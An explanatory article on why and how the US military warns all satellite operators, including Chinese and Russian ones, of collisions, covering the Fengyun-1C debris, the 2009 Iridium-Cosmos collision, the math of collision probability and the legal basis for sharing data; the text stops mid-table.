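# United States collision warnings to Chinese and Russian satellite operators

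## How space debris made the United States warn every satellite operator

The United States military tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit and warns satellite operators (the agencies, companies and military units that control satellites) when two of those objects are about to pass dangerously close to each other. The warnings are free and go to operators everywhere, including those in China and Russia. In October 2010 the State Department had to warn China that a piece of debris was approaching a working Chinese satellite. The debris came from a weather satellite that China itself had destroyed in a 2007 weapons test.

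The department warned China, but according to *US Warns PRC of Anti-Sat Debris*, a Military.com article, American officials could not tell whether anyone there had heard the message or believed it. At a conference on space debris in Germany, a US military officer asked someone he took for an officer of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, about the warning. None of the three Chinese participants admitted to knowing about it. This account comes entirely from the American side, and the warning may have reached the responsible officials in Beijing even if the three had no reason to know about it, or to say so. Frank Rose, then a deputy assistant secretary of state, said that Washington and Moscow tended to understand each other's signals about space, and added, "We don't have that kind of relationship with China."

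### Speed, size and height

Debris is any human-made object in orbit that no longer serves a purpose, from a dead satellite down to a flake of metal, and it is dangerous because of its speed. The tracking site Orbital Radar gives the remnant of the destroyed Chinese satellite a speed of about 7.45 km/s. Everything else in a circular orbit at that height moves at almost the same speed, so the speed of a collision depends on the angle at which the two paths cross. Two objects that each travel at speed v and cross at an angle θ meet at a relative speed of 2v sin(θ/2), which is about 10.5 km/s for a right angle. At that speed, a kilogram of debris has about 55 megajoules of energy, roughly thirteen times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. An aluminium ball one centimetre across weighs less than 1.5 grams but has as much energy at that speed as a one-tonne car doing 45 km/h.

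The European Space Agency (2025) estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre are in orbit, each big enough to do catastrophic damage. Surveillance networks track about 40,000 objects. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) puts the number of millimetre-sized pieces at around 100 million. A piece that small will not break up a satellite, but it can pierce a fuel tank or damage a battery. NASA ranks such hits as the most likely way for debris to end a mission in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km and holds most satellites. Nobody can track these pieces, so operators get no warning of them. *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026) describes how debris cracked a window of China's Shenzhou-20 crew spacecraft in November 2025, forcing China to launch an uncrewed spacecraft in an emergency.

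Warnings can only help prevent collisions with large objects, which are rarer than collisions with small ones. They still matter because large objects are the source of future debris. Objects of 10 cm or more hold over 99% of the mass in orbit, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2010), and when two of them collide, they break into fragments of every size.

How long the fragments stay in orbit depends mainly on their height, because the air that slows them thins out quickly with altitude. In 1985 the United States destroyed a satellite at 525 km in a weapons test. Johnson, Stansbery and colleagues (2007) report in *The Characteristics and Consequences of the Break-up of the Fengyun-1C Spacecraft* that trackers catalogued 285 pieces from it and that none remained in orbit. The Chinese test took place at about 860 km. Six months later only 13 of its catalogued fragments had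 fallen, and Johnson and colleagues expected most of the rest to stay up for decades and some for more than a century. Shape also matters, because a light, broad scrap catches more air for its weight and comes down sooner than a solid lump.

The whole population shows the same pattern. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a running count in *Satellite and Debris Population* (2026), on Jonathan's Space Pages. For 26 October 2026, it lists 14,641 working satellites and 34 pieces of catalogued debris (excluding dead satellites, rocket stages and discarded parts) in the lower part of low Earth orbit. The upper part has 1,457 working satellites and 9,170 pieces of debris.

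### The Kessler effect

In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler argued that orbital debris could begin to multiply through collisions. N objects form about N²/2 pairs that could collide, so doubling the number of objects in a layer of space produces about four times as many collisions. Drag removes only a roughly fixed share of the objects each year. Above some density, collisions therefore add fragments faster than drag clears them, the fragments cause further collisions, and the layer eventually becomes too dangerous to use.

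In the models, the cascade develops gradually. NASA ran a simulation in which nobody launched anything after 2006. The number of large objects in low Earth orbit stayed roughly level for about fifty years, as new fragments offset those that fell, and then rose for the rest of the 200-year simulation. In 2010, NASA predicted that if launches continued, there would be eight or nine collisions between catalogued objects over the following forty years, about one every five years. It expected around half of them to be catastrophic.

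Recent projections show a similar pace but a somewhat worse outcome. ESA (2026) finds that current practices could lead to a cascade of collisions "over the next centuries", and that debris in low Earth orbit will keep increasing even if all launches stop. It projects that in two hundred years the risk to the orbital environment will be four times the level it treats as a first target for sustainable use. Most new fragments still come from other causes, chiefly explosions of old rocket stages and satellites. Kessler's mechanism is a reason to prevent each large collision, since the fragments outlast the satellites and governments involved, but it does not mean that the next collision will make an orbit unusable.

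### The destruction of Fengyun-1C, January 2007

China launched the weather satellite Fengyun-1C in 1999. It had a mass of about 960 kg and consisted of a cube 1.5 m on a side with two solar panels. By January 2007 it still responded to commands but no longer returned much weather data. On 11 January, China fired a missile from or near its Xichang launch centre, carrying an interceptor that hit the satellite at around 9 km/s, fast enough that it needed no explosive. China was testing an anti-satellite weapon, which is meant to disable or destroy satellites. Nobody had tested one in space for more than twenty years.

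China did not announce the test. The American magazine *Aviation Week* disclosed it on 17 January, and Chinese officials acknowledged it on 23 January. Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese ASAT Likely Made Massive Debris* (2007) quotes a spokesman for the US National Security Council, who called the test "inconsistent with the spirit of cooperation" that both countries wanted in civil space.

About a day after the impact, operators of the Haystack radar in Massachusetts pointed it at the plane of the satellite's orbit. They usually saw 5 to 10 objects an hour at such angles, but this time they counted 290. By July the United States was following more than 2,300 fragments and had entered 1,967 of them in its catalogue, the military's list of tracked objects and their orbits. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the break-up had added more than a third to the catalogued population of low Earth orbit,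 which had taken fifty years to build up. NASA's standard model of break-ups predicted about 1,000 fragments above 10 cm. The first radar data suggested more than 1,600, although the researchers cautioned that some of the early size estimates might be too high. The count kept rising as trackers identified more pieces, and Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from an American organisation that studies space security, puts the final number of trackable pieces at 3,536.

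Some fragments went into higher orbits and others into lower ones, and within months their orbital planes had spread around the Earth. Satellites throughout low Earth orbit began to encounter them. American civil and military weather satellites used almost the same orbit as Fengyun-1C. In June 2007 NASA moved its Terra satellite, which flew some 150 km below the site of the impact, because a 35 cm fragment was going to pass about 19 m away. Chinese satellites were also at risk, and the October 2010 warning concerned one of many such encounters.

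Much of the debris from Fengyun-1C is still in orbit. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in the spring of 2026. McDowell's figure for October was 2,652. Neither count is broken down by test, but Fengyun-1C must account for most of the remaining pieces. The fragments from the American test of 1985 are gone, and the Soviet tests of 1968 to 1982 had left about 300 pieces in orbit by 2007. A Russian test in 2021 was at a lower altitude, and most of its fragments re-entered within several years, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). That leaves perhaps 2,000 pieces or more from the Chinese test nearly twenty years later. ESA still lists them among the objects that came close to typical satellites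 during 2025.

### The collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, February 2009

Two years after the Chinese test, Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. It was the first accidental collision between two large intact satellites, and no warning preceded it. Iridium 33's operator might have moved the satellite if it had known in time.

American sensors could track both satellites, which were much larger than the minimum of 10 cm or so for low Earth orbit. But foreseeing a collision also requires projecting the paths of tracked objects forward and checking which of them will come near each other, which the military calls screening. The Joint Space Operations Center, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, did this work. Major Duane Bird, in *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data*, a 2010 paper for US Strategic Command, says that in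 January 2009 the center screened fewer than 200 of about 1,100 active satellites, those that the Department of Defense considered the highest priority. He concedes that decades of experience in tracking had not produced the equipment or the procedures to prevent the collision.

The center updated its predictions for the International Space Station about three times a day, and for most of NASA's other satellites about once a day. Operators without that service could look up orbits that the military had published on the internet for years, but those came from a simplified model that describes a satellite's average path. Bird considered them too inaccurate for predicting close approaches. His paper describes an operator that used them in 2010 to dodge a piece of debris and told the center afterwards. The center checked with its better data and found that the object would have passed at a distance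 too great for an emergency warning, so in the center's view the operator had used fuel on an unnecessary manoeuvre.

Together the test and the collision produced about 5,000 objects larger than 10 cm and enlarged the catalogue by about half. NASA noted in 2025 that they more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km. During 2009 NASA moved its spacecraft eight times to avoid collisions, and the French once moved a satellite that flew alongside some of them. Debris from Fengyun-1C caused two of these nine manoeuvres, and debris from Cosmos 2251 caused one.

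### From 200 satellites to all of them

After the collision, Strategic Command reviewed its procedures, bought computing power and took on more analysts. By September 2010 the center was screening every active satellite, whoever owned it. It used its most accurate orbits, calculated by adding up the separate forces on an object, such as drag, the pull of the Moon and Sun, and the pressure of sunlight. It checked each satellite against everything it tracked, including some 6,000 objects missing from the public catalogue because they were secret or because analysts had not yet traced them to a launch. Congress gave the command new authority to share such data outside the US government, and the command's lawyers agreed on thresholds of distance and time at which it could contact any operator.

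Cynthia Wilson and Corey Best of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, officers who later ran the service, wrote in a conference paper reported by Defense Daily that the collision led to the decision to give data "to all satellite owners and operators". The Air Force had already been sharing data with companies and foreign operators under a pilot programme, but the collision changed whose satellites were checked. The Chinese test had not prompted that change, although it had made a larger cloud of debris in a more lasting orbit. Two years after the test, the center was still screening fewer than one active satellite in five. The collision showed, as the test had not, that a satellite outside the Pentagon's list of priorities could be hit and create debris that threatened the satellites on the list.

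The Air Force ran the pilot programme until 22 December 2009, when Strategic Command took over data sharing and the Joint Space Operations Center continued the screening. The center's successor at Vandenberg is the Combined Space Operations Center. According to Secure World Foundation (2024), the 18th Space Defense Squadron of the US Space Force maintains the catalogue there, which the military uses to produce warnings for all operators. The 19th Space Defense Squadron shares the flight safety work. In 2018 a presidential directive assigned the service for civil and commercial operators to the Department of Commerce, which has been building its own system, while the military still maintains the catalogue.

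These units now watch far more satellites than they did in early 2009, when about 1,100 were active. Jonathan's Space Pages counted 17,098 active satellites on 26 October 2026, of which 11,148 belonged to Starlink, the internet network of the American company SpaceX. The catalogue held 34,946 objects in orbit. Other totals are higher, such as NASA's figure of about 50,000 large trackable objects, partly because sensors detect many objects that analysts cannot tie to a particular launch.

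China has also become a much larger satellite operator. In January 2010 the American catalogue listed 82 Chinese satellites, working and dead, and 3,062 Chinese rocket bodies and pieces of debris, most of them from Fengyun-1C. By mid-2026, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), China had 1,506 satellites in orbit and was building two large communications networks in low Earth orbit, for which it had launched 368 satellites by June.

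## Predicting a close approach and the chance of a collision

The military checks these Chinese satellites, like every other working satellite, against its whole catalogue one to three times a day. In the latest edition of its handbook on avoiding collisions, NASA (2026) divides the work into three steps: predicting which objects will pass close to each other, working out how likely they are to collide, and deciding whether to move. The Space Force squadrons do the first step for everyone. Their messages often include a probability of collision, but they have no formal duty to assess the risk, so operators do this themselves or pay someone else to. The first two steps require an estimate of where two objects will be several days from now, and of how wrong that estimate might be.

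### From observations to an orbit

The observations come from the Space Surveillance Network, a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. A radar measures an object's distance and direction, while a telescope measures only direction. Lal, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Global Trends in Space Situational Awareness (SSA) and Space Traffic Management (STM)* that the network grew out of a missile warning system. The catalogue was first meant to help the sensors find each object again, so that nobody would mistake a satellite for an incoming missile. Finding an object again takes much less accuracy than predicting a collision.

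Most of the sensors still have other duties, so analysts cannot simply order an observation of a particular piece of debris. They sort objects into priority categories and send each site a list. The site then works out which objects it can expect to detect in the time it has. Military needs and crewed spacecraft come first. Bad weather, a broken radar or a poor viewing angle can leave an object unobserved for some time.

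Six numbers define an orbit, three for the object's position at a given moment and three for its velocity. A computer starts from the previous estimate and calculates what each sensor should have measured if that estimate were right. It then adjusts the six numbers until the calculated and actual measurements agree as closely as possible. The usual method minimises the sum of [(measured − calculated)/σ]², where σ is the typical error of each measurement, so that accurate sensors count for more. The fit also shows how far the orbit could shift and still agree with the measurements. This gives the covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the object's position is in each direction.

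For most satellites, no person reviews the automatic orbit fit. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that military analysts intervene when the fit fails or in special cases, typically of military interest. NASA protects only about 100 satellites, so its analysts can refit the orbits of both objects in a close approach by hand and choose which observations to use. Newman, who works at NASA headquarters, says that the two methods can give notably different answers and that NASA should rely on its own. A Chinese satellite presumably gets the automatic fit unless its case is serious enough for an analyst to review it.

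### Screening the catalogue

The computer then predicts each object's path by calculating the forces on it. The October 2026 catalogue contains about 610 million possible pairs, of which roughly 450 million include at least one working satellite. Simple filters remove most of these pairs. For example, two objects cannot meet if one stays below 600 km and the other stays above 800 km.

For the remaining pairs, the computer looks for the moment when the distance between the two objects stops shrinking and starts to grow. At that moment their relative position r is perpendicular to their relative velocity v, so r·v = 0, and the length of r is the miss distance. The pair goes on the list if the second object enters a set volume of space around the satellite.

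Some operators send the military an ephemeris, a table of their satellite's predicted positions that can include planned manoeuvres. The squadrons screen each of these satellites twice, once with the ephemeris and once with the orbit from their own tracking. Without an ephemeris, they have only the tracked orbit, which does not account for future engine firings. Even a good ephemeris becomes outdated. In NASA's example, one that starts at midnight reaches the military at noon. If screening takes eight hours and analysis another two, the data are 22 hours old before anyone can act on them.

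Many approaches on the first list turn out to be harmless. If sensors have observed the second object too rarely, analysts can raise its priority or ask more sensors to look for it. Because this takes time, NASA asks operators in low Earth orbit for seven days of predicted positions, so that the search for better data can start early. Each new observation improves the estimate of the object's orbit and shortens the period over which analysts must project it. According to Newman, the military normally issues new results every eight hours, while NASA's analysts recalculate as soon as new tracking data arrives.

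The squadrons also screen for collisions between pieces of debris. Chiles (2020) announced in *18 SPCS now predicts debris-on-debris collisions in space* that the military had begun to publish these predictions. It had previously released only those involving an active satellite. The change raised the number of objects it screened each day by more than 350%, to over 27,000. Nobody can move either piece of debris, but the predictions show where a new cloud of fragments might appear.

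### Why the public orbits mislead

Anyone can run a similar screening with the simplified orbits that the military publishes on Space-Track, its website for satellite operators. In the previous edition of the handbook, NASA (2023) reports that, for objects that stay above 500 km, these public orbits were wrong by between 600 m and 3 km over the first three days. Operators make most of their decisions in that period.

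Public orbital data did not predict the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), a page on a website that republishes the military's data, reports that a prediction from less than two hours before the collision had the satellites missing each other by 584 m. The same list included at least one closer approach for an Iridium satellite in the coming week. An error of 584 m is normal for such data, but here it made a collision look like a miss. The operator that made a needless manoeuvre in 2010 had the opposite problem, a predicted approach that was closer than the real one.

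The public orbits also lack a usable covariance. A predicted miss of 584 m is reassuring if the typical error is 50 m but nearly meaningless if the error is 2 km. NASA compared the predicted miss distances of close approaches in low Earth orbit with their calculated probabilities of collision. Approaches with a probability above 1 in 10,000 had miss distances from less than 100 m to more than 10 km. To catch 95% of these higher-probability approaches by distance alone, an operator would have to react to everything within 10 km, including more than half of the approaches below that probability. A limit of 1 km would produce six cases with a probability below 1 in 1,000 for every one above that probability.

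The US military's precise orbits come with a covariance. Lal and colleagues write that until shortly before 2018 the US Department of Defense was the only organisation in the world, except perhaps in Russia, with information of this quality. An operator usually knows where its own satellite is, sometimes better than the American trackers do, but it needs other people's sensors to locate debris. By 2018 several countries were building their own tracking systems. One partnership, a Chinese network of telescopes in the Asia-Pacific region, excluded the United States. Lal and colleagues still expected the American data to remain the best for another decade.

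### Reducing the problem to a plane

The covariance of a position is a three-by-three matrix. The numbers on its diagonal are the squares of the typical errors in three directions, and the others show how errors in different directions are correlated. The matrix describes an ellipsoid around the predicted position, usually a long one that points along the object's path. A small error in speed or drag makes an object arrive early or late, and that error grows with every orbit. Haufe, Turco and colleagues (2026) note in *Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* that the uncertainty along the path is typically the largest, especially in low orbits with more drag.

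Each object in a close approach has such an ellipsoid, but a collision depends only on the distance between the objects. Analysts therefore subtract one predicted position from the other and, if the two errors are independent, add their covariances. They also treat each object as a sphere and count a collision if the centres come closer than R, the sum of the two radii.

The last simplification relies on the objects' high relative speed. At 10 km/s, one object moves a kilometre relative to the other in a tenth of a second. In that time, both paths are practically straight and the uncertainty stays the same. Relative to one object, the other sweeps out a straight tube of radius R. An error along the tube changes when the objects pass but not whether they touch, so analysts can ignore it and work in the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity. In that plane, the tube appears as a circle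 and the uncertainty as an ellipse.

The angle of the encounter affects how much uncertainty remains. Haufe and colleagues explain that in a head-on encounter, the errors along both paths point along the tube and drop out of the calculation. When the paths cross at an angle, some of these errors stay in the plane. The same quality of tracking can therefore give a clearer answer for one approach than for another.

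If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of collision is the part of that curve that lies inside the circle. Let x and y be the components of the miss distance along the two axes of the ellipse, and σx and σy the uncertainties in those directions. Then

P = 1/(2π·σx·σy) · ∬ exp(−½[(u/σx)² + (v/σy)²]) du dv,

where the integral runs over a circle of radius R centred on the point (x, y). When the objects are small compared with the uncertainties, the curve has nearly the same height all across the circle. The integral is then close to the area of the circle, πR², multiplied by the height at its centre:

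P ≈ R²/(2·σx·σy) · exp(−½[(x/σx)² + (y/σy)²]).

Haufe and colleagues credit this approximation to Alfriend and Akella, and warn that it diverges from more exact methods when the risk is high. The plane is also a poor model when two satellites fly near each other for a long time, because the risk accumulates gradually. NASA uses slower calculations for these encounters.

The radius R is often a guess. Newman says that the military generally counts every satellite as 5 m in size, every rocket body as 3 m and every piece of debris as 1 m. Because the probability depends on the square of R, halving the objects' combined size cuts the probability to a quarter. The military's messages also often give the probability for a square drawn around the circle, which is easier to calculate. For small objects, this raises the result by about 27%, because the square's area is that much larger than the circle's.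 Two competent organisations can therefore assign different probabilities to the same approach.

### One miss distance, three probabilities

Suppose the combined radius is 10 m and the predicted miss distance is 200 m, entirely in the x direction (y = 0). The table gives the collision probability for three levels of uncertainty.

| σx and σy | R²/(2·σx·σy) | Exponential factor | Probability of collision |
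|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m and 500 m | 0.0001 | 0.98 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 m and 50 m | 0.01 | 0.135 | about 1.4 in 1,000 |
| 40 m and 20 m | 0.0625 | 0.0000037 | about 2 in 10 million |

Operators commonly move a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. With uncertainties of 100 m and 50 m, the probability for this approach is more than ten times that limit. If new observations confirm the predicted distance and reduce the uncertainties to 40 m and 20 m, the probability falls by a factor of almost 6,000, and the operator can save the fuel by not moving the satellite. In May 2010, the center at Vandenberg began telling operators how uncertain each component of the miss distance was. Within two weeks, Bird reports, one operator said the extra information had spared it two manoeuvres.

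The first row of the table is more troubling. Its uncertainties are ten times larger than those in the second row, yet its probability is lower and falls just below the limit. Greater uncertainty has two opposing effects in the formula. It makes a predicted miss of 200 m less convincing, which raises the exponential factor, but it also spreads the possible positions over a wider area, so fewer of them fall within the circle. If σy stays at half of σx, the probability peaks at about 1.8 in 1,000 when σx is 141 m. Above that value, greater uncertainty about the objects' positions makes a collision appear less likely.

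Better data could also have revealed a danger. With uncertainties of 1,000 m and 500 m, a predicted miss of 200 m is compatible with a true miss of 20 m. If further tracking moved the estimate to 20 m and cut the uncertainties to 40 m and 20 m, the same formula would give a probability of about 5%. An operator who saw only "1 in 10,000" in the first message could not have told from it that the probability might rise this much.

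Most alarms are still false. NASA calculates that a catalogued object would pass within 20 m of a satellite at 700 km only about once in 160 years. Yet such a satellite has predicted close approaches every day, and a few each year justify action. This is expected with a collision probability limit of 1 in 10,000, because nearly all the approaches that exceed it would miss even if the operator did nothing. The probability reflects the trackers' uncertainty about whether the objects will collide.

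### What a low probability is worth

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that operators should not take a low probability at face value. In the example, if the two objects are on course to collide and the tracking happens to predict a miss distance of exactly zero, the exponential factor is 1. With uncertainties of 1,000 m and 500 m, the probability is still only 1 in 10,000. No other predicted miss distance would give a higher probability, so an operator who waits for it to exceed 1 in 10,000 will never move. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence, because the calculation strongly supports the false conclusion that the objects will miss, whatever the measurements are. They propose that operators move whenever the ellipsoids of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. Operators could choose the size of the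 ellipsoids to keep the risk of a collision below a fixed level.

NASA accepts that a low probability from poor data does not prove an approach safe, but it rejects this remedy. It cites an analysis for a satellite at 700 km in which the rule would have multiplied the number of manoeuvres by six to ten. Each manoeuvre would also have to be much larger than usual, and most missions could not sustain that. NASA also argues by analogy that someone who has no idea where two cars are in a large car park would sensibly guess that they are not next to each other, because most pairs of spaces are far apart. Satellites already run a large risk from objects that nobody tracks, and operators do nothing about those. NASA therefore thinks it would be odd to demand a large manoeuvre when the data are very poor but none when there are no data.

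This is a good argument against moving the satellite, but a weaker one for doing nothing more, because a catalogued object, unlike an untracked one, can be observed again. Where a collision would create a lot of debris, NASA suggests calculating the highest collision probability that any plausible uncertainty could produce for the predicted miss distance. If even that is below the limit, there is little reason to worry. In the example it is about 1.8 in 1,000, well above the limit, so the approach deserves more tracking even though the first estimate looked acceptable. An operator needs the miss distance and uncertainties to run this test, so the contents of the military's warnings matter as much as how it calculates them.

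### Where the errors come from

In low orbits, air drag is usually the hardest force to forecast. A satellite that loses height moves into a smaller, faster orbit and arrives early. For a nearly circular orbit, a height difference of Δh shifts the satellite along its path by about 3π·Δh per orbit. Suppose a satellite at around 400 km sinks by 100 m a day, and the forecast of air density is wrong by 10%. After three days, the predicted height is wrong by only 30 m, but the position along the path is wrong by about 6.5 km, because the error has built up over some 46 orbits. After one day, the error along the path would have been about 700 m. This error grows with the square of the time, which is why late observations are valuable and why NASA tells operators of satellites below 500 km to send three ephemerides a day, while one is enough at higher altitudes.

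Solar storms make these predictions less accurate because they heat the upper atmosphere and cause it to expand, so the air at a satellite's height can become several times denser within hours. Nobody can reliably forecast the strength of a storm several days ahead. If one arrives after the last observations, all objects in low orbits begin to run ahead of their predicted positions, and the covariance may not include this error. The storm also undermines the assumption that the two objects' errors are independent, because both fly through the same badly forecast air. Even so, *Atmospheric Density Uncertainty Quantification for Satellite Conjunction Assessment* (2019) notes that the probability of a collision barely changes if the shift in miss distance is small compared with the covariance.

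A manoeuvre can make a prediction wrong within a single orbit. About eight hours before it hit Cosmos 2251, Iridium 33 fired its thruster twice in a routine correction that raised its orbit by 8.3 m. By the same rule of thumb, the satellite then fell about 80 m further behind where it would otherwise have been on each orbit, and was more than 350 m behind by the time of the collision. Its operator had no established way of telling the military about the correction, and eight hours was too short for the trackers to detect it. A screening that morning with the precise catalogue would therefore have started from the wrong orbit for Iridium 33. Predicting the collision would have required both the military's data on Cosmos 2251 and the operator's plans for Iridium 33.

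Trackers can miss larger manoeuvres too. Bird describes a newly launched satellite that the center listed in its temporary transfer orbit for several days after it had climbed to its final orbit. Sensors had detected it there, but analysts had recorded it as an unidentified object, and nobody had asked the operator. The center changed its procedures afterwards. Screening with operators' ephemerides now deals with much of this problem, but only for operators willing to share their plans.

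The catalogue also omits most objects above 1 cm, which are large enough to end a mission. In 2023 NASA expected a new radar, the Space Fence, to lower the size limit in low Earth orbit from about 10 cm to about 5 cm. NASA thought the catalogue might grow to between 30,000 and 50,000 objects, but a 2020 model by its debris specialists contained more than 300,000 above 1 cm. At best, then, about one in six of these objects would appear in a warning. On ESA's more recent estimate of 1.2 million, the share is closer to one in thirty.

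## Deciding whom to warn and how much to tell them

The military needs legal authority to warn an operator when screening finds a dangerous approach. That authority comes from Section 2274 of Title 10, the part of US federal law that governs the armed forces. The section, titled *Space situational awareness services and information*, allows the Secretary of Defense to give tracking data and related services to anyone outside the US government, and to obtain data from them. This includes foreign governments and foreign companies, with no exception for China, Russia or any other country.

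### The conditions in Section 2274

The Secretary must first determine that sharing is consistent with the national security interests of the United States. Since 1 January 2024 a stricter test has applied, and the Secretary may share only what is necessary to meet those interests. A warning to a Chinese operator must therefore serve American security, whereas before it only had to do that security no harm. This is easy to argue for a serious close approach, because fragments of a Chinese satellite would threaten American ones, but harder for routine services such as checking a Chinese operator's planned manoeuvres for new risks.

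Congress added the stricter test in August 2018, the same year a presidential directive assigned civil warnings to the Department of Commerce. The delay until 2024 presumably gave Commerce time to take over. Commerce's system was not ready by then, and the military continued to serve operators around the world.

The recipient must also sign an agreement to pay any charge, to get the Secretary's approval before passing the data to anyone else, and to accept any other terms the Secretary considers necessary. In 2010 Strategic Command charged nothing. Bird thought it wrong to bill an operator for data that could keep its satellite from breaking into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The section also protects the United States, and anyone acting for it, from lawsuits over the data. An operator that loses a satellite after a late or mistaken warning therefore has no claim in an American court,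 and officers can pass on uncertain predictions without fear of liability.

By September 2010 the command had agreements with 16 organisations, which together operated more than 230 satellites. It could sign with companies but was still waiting for permission to sign with governments. It therefore very probably had no agreement with the Chinese government a month later, when the State Department warned China about debris from its own weapons test. U.S. Space Command's *Space-Track.org Demonstration*, an undated talk for satellite operators, gives a later count of 142 companies, 35 countries and 7 academic organisations with agreements. The talk does not name the countries, and there is no public evidence that either China or Russia has ever signed.

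### Warning operators who have signed nothing

The emergency criteria that the lawyers approved after the 2009 collision fill this gap. Bird writes that they apply to every operator, with or without an agreement. The United States warns China and Russia under these criteria.

The legal reasoning for sending collision warnings without an agreement is unclear. Section 2274 makes an agreement a condition of sharing and has no exception for emergencies. The lawyers may have concluded that a warning of imminent danger is not a service the section regulates. If they were wrong, the practical consequences would be small, because the protection from lawsuits also covers data shared in breach of the section.

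In 2010 the command warned the operator of a satellite in low Earth orbit if another object was predicted to pass within 1 km overall and within 200 m vertically in the next 72 hours. The vertical limit made sense because a satellite's predicted position is usually least certain along its path, so a predicted gap in height is more reliable than an equal gap along the path. For higher orbits, the command gave a warning if the predicted miss distance was under 5 km within 72 hours.

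The current criteria use the probability of collision instead of the vertical limit. *Advancing Concepts for Global Coordination on SSA*, by Borowitz, Pérez Hernández and colleagues, says that an approach in low Earth orbit is an emergency if it is less than three days away, the miss distance is under 1 km and the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, the limits are still 5 km and three days.

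In low Earth orbit, the effect of the change in criteria depends on how well the trackers know the two orbits. The table applies both sets of criteria to four invented approaches less than three days away, again with a combined radius of 10 m.

| Predicted miss distance | Uncertainty sideways and vertically | Probability of collision | Warning in 2010 | Warning now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m overall, 100 m vertically | 100 m and 20 m | practically zero | Yes | No |
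| 300 m, all vertical | 500 m and 200 m | about 1 in 6,000 | No | Yes |
| 0 m | 1,500 m and 500 m | about 1 in 15,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,500 m, all sideways | 1,500 m and 100 m | about 1 in 5,000 | No | No |

The first two rows show why the military would prefer probability. The old criteria produced a needless alarm when tracking was good and missed a real danger when it was poorer. But in the third row, using probability means the operator gets no warning even though the best estimate is a direct hit. The false confidence that Balch and colleagues described now affects the decision to warn as well as the decision to move.

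In the fourth row, the probability is twice the threshold, but the 1 km limit prevents a warning. NASA's comparison of miss distances with probabilities showed that such cases occur. An operator that has registered its satellites with the military could see the last two approaches in its routine messages, but one that relies on emergency warnings would receive no warning of either.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

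Any warning threshold misses some dangers and raises some false alarms, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Space Command posts an average of 650,000 conjunction data messages a day on Space-Track for just over 10,000 working satellites, or about 64 per satellite. Most are about harmless approaches or update an earlier message. If officers treated every message as an emergency, operators would soon stop paying attention.

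The probability at which an operator should move a satellite depends on the costs. Suppose a collision would destroy a satellite worth $200 million, and a manoeuvre costs $20,000 in fuel and lost service. Moving is worthwhile if the probability of collision exceeds 20,000/200,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. An operator that also counted the harm the debris would do to others would move at a lower probability. Reading a warning is much less expensive than a manoeuvre, so the threshold for sending one should be lower than the threshold for moving. But the American emergency threshold is 1 in 10,000, the same probability at which operators commonly move. An operator that receives only emergency warnings therefore gets no notice while the probability is still rising towards that threshold.

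The European Union's tracking partnership uses two levels. In low Earth orbit, it recommends treating an approach as high interest if the collision probability exceeds 1 in 2,000 and three days or less remain. It then encourages operators to coordinate and manoeuvre. At the lower level, it studies the approach further and asks operators to stay vigilant. An approach with a probability of 1 in 5,000 could therefore meet the American threshold for an emergency but fall below the level at which the Europeans encourage a manoeuvre. The American threshold comes with no recommended action, and Space Command tells operators that it cannot advise them what to do. China has disputed whether the American thresholds are a suitable measure of danger.

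The time limit involves a similar choice, because a longer limit would give operators more time but make the predictions less accurate. Bird conceded that 72 hours was not much time to analyse the data, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. His command considered asking the lawyers for a longer period but gave other work priority. Operators with an agreement did not have this problem, because they could choose when the center would notify them.

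### Three levels of service

Outside emergencies, what an operator learns depends on its standing with Space Command, which offers three levels of service.

Anyone with a free Space-Track account gets the basic service. It includes the simplified orbits, predictions of when objects will fall back to Earth, basic details of predicted approaches between pieces of debris, and the public catalogue, which lists each object's name, country, launch date, rough size and orbit. Space Command counts more than 180,000 accounts from over 190 countries, nearly every country in the world, so some almost certainly belong to Chinese and Russian users.

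The second level is misleadingly called emergency services. Operators of working satellites can use it if they have an account and submit a registration form with details of the organisation, the satellite and its launch. They receive conjunction data messages for their satellites, including for approaches that fall short of the emergency criteria. They can also look up any contact details and planned manoeuvres that other operators have chosen to share. Because this level requires no signed sharing agreement, a Chinese company willing to register its satellites with the US military could get most of the useful data without its government signing anything.

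Operators that sign an agreement get the advanced service, which provides more information and faster responses. In 2010 the main benefit was that the center would check operators' routine manoeuvres in advance, so that they did not steer their satellites into the path of another object.

### What a conjunction data message contains

The first emergency warnings gave only the name of the approaching object, the time of closest approach, and the overall miss distance with its components in three directions. Many operators told the center that they could not judge from this whether the approach was dangerous. They also could not work out how far, or in which direction, to move. An operator had to propose a manoeuvre, wait for the center to screen it, and propose another if the new miss distance was still too small. Bird compares this to Marco Polo, a game in which a blindfolded player finds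 the others by calling out and listening for their replies.

In July 2010, two months after it began adding uncertainties to its warnings, the center introduced full messages with the position, velocity and covariance of both objects. By September these were going to the operators of about half of all working satellites, and Bird wanted every operator to have them. He was also preparing to propose an international format to the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, which sets technical standards for space agencies. The American and European systems now both follow the committee's standard for conjunction data messages. The main fields are these:

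| Field | Content | Use to the operator |
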